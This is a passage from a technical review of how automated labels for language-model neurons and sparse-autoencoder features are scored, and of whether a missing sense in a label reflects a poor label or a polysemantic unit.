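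The explainer, which the paper calls an interpreter, tests words on the function and writes a description. Its prompt includes a warning that the function may respond to more than one concept and an instruction to describe them all, the opposite of the "do not make lists" rule in Paulo and colleagues' prompt. A judge then gets the description and ten sets of three words, and has to pick the one word in each set that activates the function. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

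GPT-4 scored 0.56 on these functions when it had to think of all the words itself. It tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids. When it was given ten words, two of them related to the function, it scored 0.89.

An explainer can get a high average score while missing the second sense of every function that has two. Suppose the test words come equally from a function's two subjects and the description names only one. The judge gets five sets right and guesses on the other five, for a score of about 0.67. If an explainer described all 140 single-subject functions perfectly and named just one subject for each of the other 60, its average would be 0.90. GPT-4's score of 0.89 is consistent with this pattern but doesn't show that it occurred.

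Schwettmann and colleagues found this weakness in a related group of functions, which link one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, but return "undefined" in one region. The explainer almost never discovered the exception. Its descriptions of these functions still scored slightly higher than those of functions without an exception, because only two of the ten tests came from the affected region. The researchers suggest taking more tests from that region when the exception matters, which gives the exception more weight.

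The judge's accuracy on the two-subject functions could easily be reported separately for each subject, too. This would measure per-sense recall with the senses known exactly. Schwettmann and colleagues mention identifying the parts of such functions as a possible use of the collection. Success on these functions wouldn't guarantee success on real units, because both subjects are common enough to find by trying words, and neither is designed to be rarer or weaker than the other.

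### Where the groups come from

The number of senses found in a real unit depends partly on the procedure. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) always divides a neuron's examples into two groups and measures how far apart the groups are. PRISM always makes five groups, and its developers leave the effect of other numbers to future work. NeuronScope accepts any group of at least two sentences. These procedures would therefore assign two, five or some other number of senses to a unit that has three.

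Using a fixed number of groups makes rare senses especially easy to miss. If a sense accounts for ten of PRISM's 1,000 excerpts, k-means will probably put those ten in a larger group, and the 20 excerpts that Gemini reads may include none of them. A more frequent sense may fill several groups.

The scores also depend on the encoder. A general text encoder groups texts with similar subjects, but the unit may respond to something else. Suppose an encoder sorts the running unit's texts by style, with news reports in one group and forum posts in another, and each group contains four baseball texts for every Python error. "Baseball" then has a recall of 0.8 in both groups, so the missing sense looks like ordinary noise even though the recall is calculated correctly. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) proposes "neuron embeddings" as a basis for measuring how many distinct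 behaviours a neuron has. These might avoid some of this problem if they reflect what the neuron responds to.

People and models may name the same groups differently. In a small check of PRISM, one of the researchers labelled the groups for six units without seeing Gemini's labels. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, both sets of labels mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the researcher also wrote "separation" and "encryption", where Gemini wrote about recollection and personal experiences. They still agreed that the neuron was polysemantic, and the researcher's ratings correlated highly with the automatic scores across the six units.

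Some researchers test whether the groups are real before counting them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) checks whether the image patches that activate a neuron in an image model form separate clusters, whether the clusters match different known classes, and whether each cluster fits a distinct description. If k-means split a single sense into two clusters, they would probably fail at least one of these checks, but two real senses could also fail if the known classes didn't include them.

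*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that evidence for a single meaning depends on how finely one divides concepts, and on the test data, the explainer and the judge. Per-sense recall depends on the same choices. A researcher can reduce this dependence by sorting activating texts that weren't used to write the labels, and by repeating the calculation with another encoder and another number of groups. If "baseball" keeps scoring near zero on a group full of Python errors, the missing sense is unlikely to be a product of the clustering. If the low-scoring group changes each time, the researcher should read its texts before adding a label for them.

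## Whether a missing sense counts against the label or against the unit

A detection score of 0.75 can come from a poor label for a unit with one sense or from the best single-sense label for a unit with several. Suppose the label "home runs" gets this score for a unit that fires on all baseball texts, half of which mention home runs. The label is too narrow, since "baseball" would score 1. Now suppose "baseball" scores 0.75 for a unit that fires equally often on baseball and on Python errors. No label that names only one of that unit's senses can score higher.

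### Splitting the shortfall

Let $s$ be a label's score, and let $s^*_K$ be the best score that any label naming at most $K$ concepts could get for the same unit. The shortfall from a perfect score then has two parts:

$$1-s = (1-s^*_K) + (s^*_K-s).$$

The part in the first brackets comes from the unit, because no label of the permitted length can avoid it. The rest comes from the label. For "home runs", the label accounts for the whole 0.25. For "baseball" on the two-sense unit, the unit accounts for all of it if $K$ is 1, and the label does if $K$ is 2. So the split between label and unit depends partly on how long researchers allow a label to be.

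Nobody can try every label for a real unit, but finding a better one gives a minimum for how much of the shortfall from a perfect score was due to the old label. A wider sample of examples raised the buffer feature's detection score from 0.74 to 0.93, so at least 0.19 of the 0.26 shortfall came from the label.

Paulo and colleagues give three uses for scores: finding features with no simple label, tuning the explainer, and detecting poor autoencoders. Tuning the explainer involves comparing labels for the same units, so the part of the shortfall due to the unit cancels out. To compare autoencoders, researchers average scores over different units and treat each average as a property of the autoencoder. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, measures an autoencoder's interpretability by its SAEBench detection score.

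These two uses favour opposite rules about whether a label may list several senses. If the explainer may name only one sense, an autoencoder that gives baseball and Python errors separate units will outscore one that mixes them in a single unit, as it should in a comparison of autoencoders. But the explainer then can't write the most accurate label for the mixed unit, "baseball or Python error messages". If lists are allowed, both autoencoders can score 1.

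### The case for tolerating one-sense labels

The argument for accepting one-sense labels is that strong activations matter most to the model's output, weak ones are often noise, and short labels are more useful than long ones. If all three hold, it makes sense to name only the sense that activates the unit most strongly.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) support the premise about strength with features from a one-layer language model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate one of these features. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. They argue that interpreting the large activations correctly matters most, because these change the model's predictions more. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is linear apart from a rescaling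 step. They acknowledge that for larger models the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics.

Even if a unit's effect is proportional to its activation, that wouldn't justify discounting a weak sense as much as simulation correlation does, because that score depends on squared activation. For the unit that fires on 500 baseball passages at strength 10 and 500 Python passages at strength 3, Python accounts for 23% of the total activation but only 8% of the squared activation. Proportional effects also give no reason to leave out a sense that is rare but strong.

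The premise about length is untested. Paulo and colleagues write that they believe shorter labels are "generally more useful" and plan to include length in future metrics. A length penalty could easily reverse the ranking of labels. For the unit in the running example, "baseball or Python error messages" has a detection score 0.10 higher than "baseball" but is four words longer, so any penalty above 0.025 per word would give the one-sense label the higher score.

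The evidence on whether weak activations are noise is mixed. Bricken and colleagues found that their interpretations fitted weaker activations less well, and suggest this may be because a learned feature lies at a slight angle to the one they wanted. But they warn that many neurons seem to have one meaning in their top examples and turn out to have several at lower activations, and they suspect the same of some of their own features. If so, dismissing weak activations as noise may discard the evidence of a missing sense.

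Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used intruder detection to test whether weak activations have a pattern. In this task, a person or language model reads five excerpts with marked tokens. Four come from the same tenth of a feature's activation range, and the reader tries to pick out the fifth, which doesn't activate the feature. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% across the whole activation range.

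Weak activations are therefore not all noise, at least in the small model they studied, but they may follow the same pattern as the strong ones. In another version of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature and the intruder differed only in strength. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. When the intruder was a strong excerpt among weak ones, accuracy was at or below chance. If the weak activations of a typical feature had one clear second sense, a strong excerpt should have stood out among them too. They are probably a mixture of texts that resemble the strong ones and texts that don't.

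### What goes wrong when a reader takes the label as complete

Someone who reads "baseball" as a full description of the example unit will misread a fifth of its activations on the original collection and all of them on a collection of program logs. A sense that is rare in the test corpus may be common where someone later uses the label, so a small penalty during testing doesn't guarantee a small error in use. Someone who switches the unit off to stop the model from writing about baseball may also change how the model handles error messages.

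One-sense labels also cause problems for people searching for a concept. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example. The neuron most similar in activity to the Arabic feature was only slightly similar. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, including a small amount of Arabic, and a search of labels written from top examples would probably miss it.

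*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of a later Anthropic paper that named features from their top examples, argues that a feature's usefulness depends on whether it really is what those examples show. It suggests that feature pages should state what fraction of the activations falls in each range of strength. Keeping labels short is a good reason to leave out details, but not to hide that they exist. A similar note on the label, such as "Baseball (80% of firing texts)", would remove much of the danger of misleading readers, because it is still short and readers can see that something is missing.

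### Four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to show what is wrong with a label by giving it four scores:

- Clarity compares the unit's activations on texts that a language model writes from the label with its activations on ordinary text.
- Responsiveness uses real texts. A language model rates whether each one contains the label's concept, and the score measures how well the unit's activations separate those that do from those that don't.
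- Purity uses the same rated texts and measures whether the strongest activations belong only to the label's concept.
- Faithfulness measures how much altering the unit's activation can increase the share of outputs that contain the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$. Purity is the average precision,

$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where $j$ runs over all possible activation cut-offs, starting with the strictest. Here $p_j$ is the share of texts above the cut-off that fit the label, and $r_j$ is the share of texts fitting the label that lie above it. Puri and colleagues call these precision and recall, with the unit as the detector, so their precision corresponds to a label's recall.

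Purity is the score that falls when a label omits a sense. The standard test uses 500 real texts, 50 from the strongest activations and the rest from lower ranges. If the example unit fires equally strongly on baseball and Python errors, about ten of the top 50 texts will contain Python errors. The label "baseball" then has a purity of about 0.80, a responsiveness of about 0.96 and a clarity of 0.998.

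As in other tests that favour the strongest activations, this result changes if one sense activates the neuron more strongly than the other. The purity of "baseball" will be close to 1 if the baseball sense is stronger and close to 0 if the Python error sense is stronger.

Puri and colleagues found a real neuron with near-zero purity in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its label described names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", and had a simulation score of 0.77, with good clarity and responsiveness. But the neuron also fired on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in code. A label about "is" had much higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness. Puri and colleagues consider this second label more accurate, though it also leaves out most of what they found the neuron fires on.

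They also compared a random sample of neurons from this model with the tenth of the sample with the highest simulation scores. The top tenth had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness, and its purity was worse. Selecting labels by simulation score may therefore favour labels that miss a sense.

Can low purity show that the unit is at fault? Puri and colleagues allow a unit to respond to unrelated topics as long as its label describes all of them, which makes a missing sense the label's fault. But when another label captured only a unit's main concept, they took its low purity as a sign that the unit was polysemantic. Their average scores, all from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, show how hard it is to separate the two:

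| Units | Source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 16,000-feature autoencoder | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Same autoencoder | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Same autoencoder | Llama 3.2 1B as explainer | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Same autoencoder | GPT-4o as explainer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

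Features scored 0.08 higher on purity than neurons, which Puri and colleagues attribute to features having fewer meanings. But when they replaced Neuronpedia's labels with their own for the same autoencoder, purity rose by 0.09, and the choice of explainer made an even larger difference. Low purity is a good sign that a label doesn't cover the strongest activations, but we can't tell from it whether a better short label exists.

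### Scoring a unit without a label

Intruder detection avoids this problem because it uses no labels. Paulo and Belrose point out that label-based scores mix up how interpretable a feature is with how well it has been described. They also question whether every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits in a few words. On 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

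A unit with several senses loses points in this test, whatever its label. Suppose the example unit fires equally strongly on baseball and Python errors, and a perfect judge groups texts by subject. When three of the activating excerpts are about baseball and one contains a Python error, the judge can't tell the error from the intruder. The same happens with three errors and one baseball text. Together, these two cases make up 44% of tests, and if the judge guesses between the two candidates each time, its average accuracy over all tests is 78%.

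But if the unit fires at strength 10 on baseball and 4 on Python errors, the score rises to 100%. All four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the activation range, so they always share a sense. The version with excerpts of different strengths would reveal the second sense, but it could also respond to a single sense that varies in degree.

Using intruder detection alongside a label score can help show whether a low score comes from the label or the unit. If people can find the intruder but the label has a low detection score, the unit probably has a pattern that the label misses. If both scores are low, the problem is more likely in the unit. In Paulo and Belrose's data, human intruder accuracy correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.50, so label scores partly reflect the unit.

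### Scores as measures of an autoencoder

A high average label score can also come from units that are too simple to have a second sense. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. Fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared scored near chance.

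The features from the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. One short label can cover such a feature completely, so its high score may be correct. But the score doesn't show that the model has learned anything. An autoencoder full of single-token features could outscore one whose features are more abstract and harder to label, even if the abstract ones are more useful for understanding the model.

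The size of the autoencoder has a similar effect. Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for larger autoencoders, but Puri and colleagues found lower ones when they increased the number of features from 16,000 to 65,000. Clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. They suspect that the larger autoencoder's concepts are narrower and that the explainer has more trouble describing them precisely. If so, the larger autoencoder scored lower because of its labels, even though its units may have been cleaner.

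Part of a score may come from neither the label nor the unit, as with the layout giveaways that Chen found. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, on the smaller of their two language models, the choice of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The type of autoencoder accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any metric on either model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* likewise reports that it is hard to show statistically significant differences between types of autoencoder using automatic scores.

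Van der Ben and colleagues also replaced one explainer with another. In the two language models they tested, lasting differences between features accounted for 75% and 85% of the variation in detection scores, but only 48% and 29% of the variation in purity scores. This suggests that detection depends more on the unit than on which model writes the label. But two explainers that read similar examples may leave out the same sense, so their agreement doesn't show that either label is complete.

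Purity was especially unstable when the researchers drew new activating examples. The draw accounted for 67% and 62% of its variance, and lasting differences between features accounted for almost none. A missing sense could cause this instability by appearing in one draw but not another, though ordinary sampling noise could too. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws before attributing a difference in scores to a difference between autoencoders. Repeated draws would also help in judging a single label, because a low purity that appears in only one draw is weak evidence against either the label or the unit.
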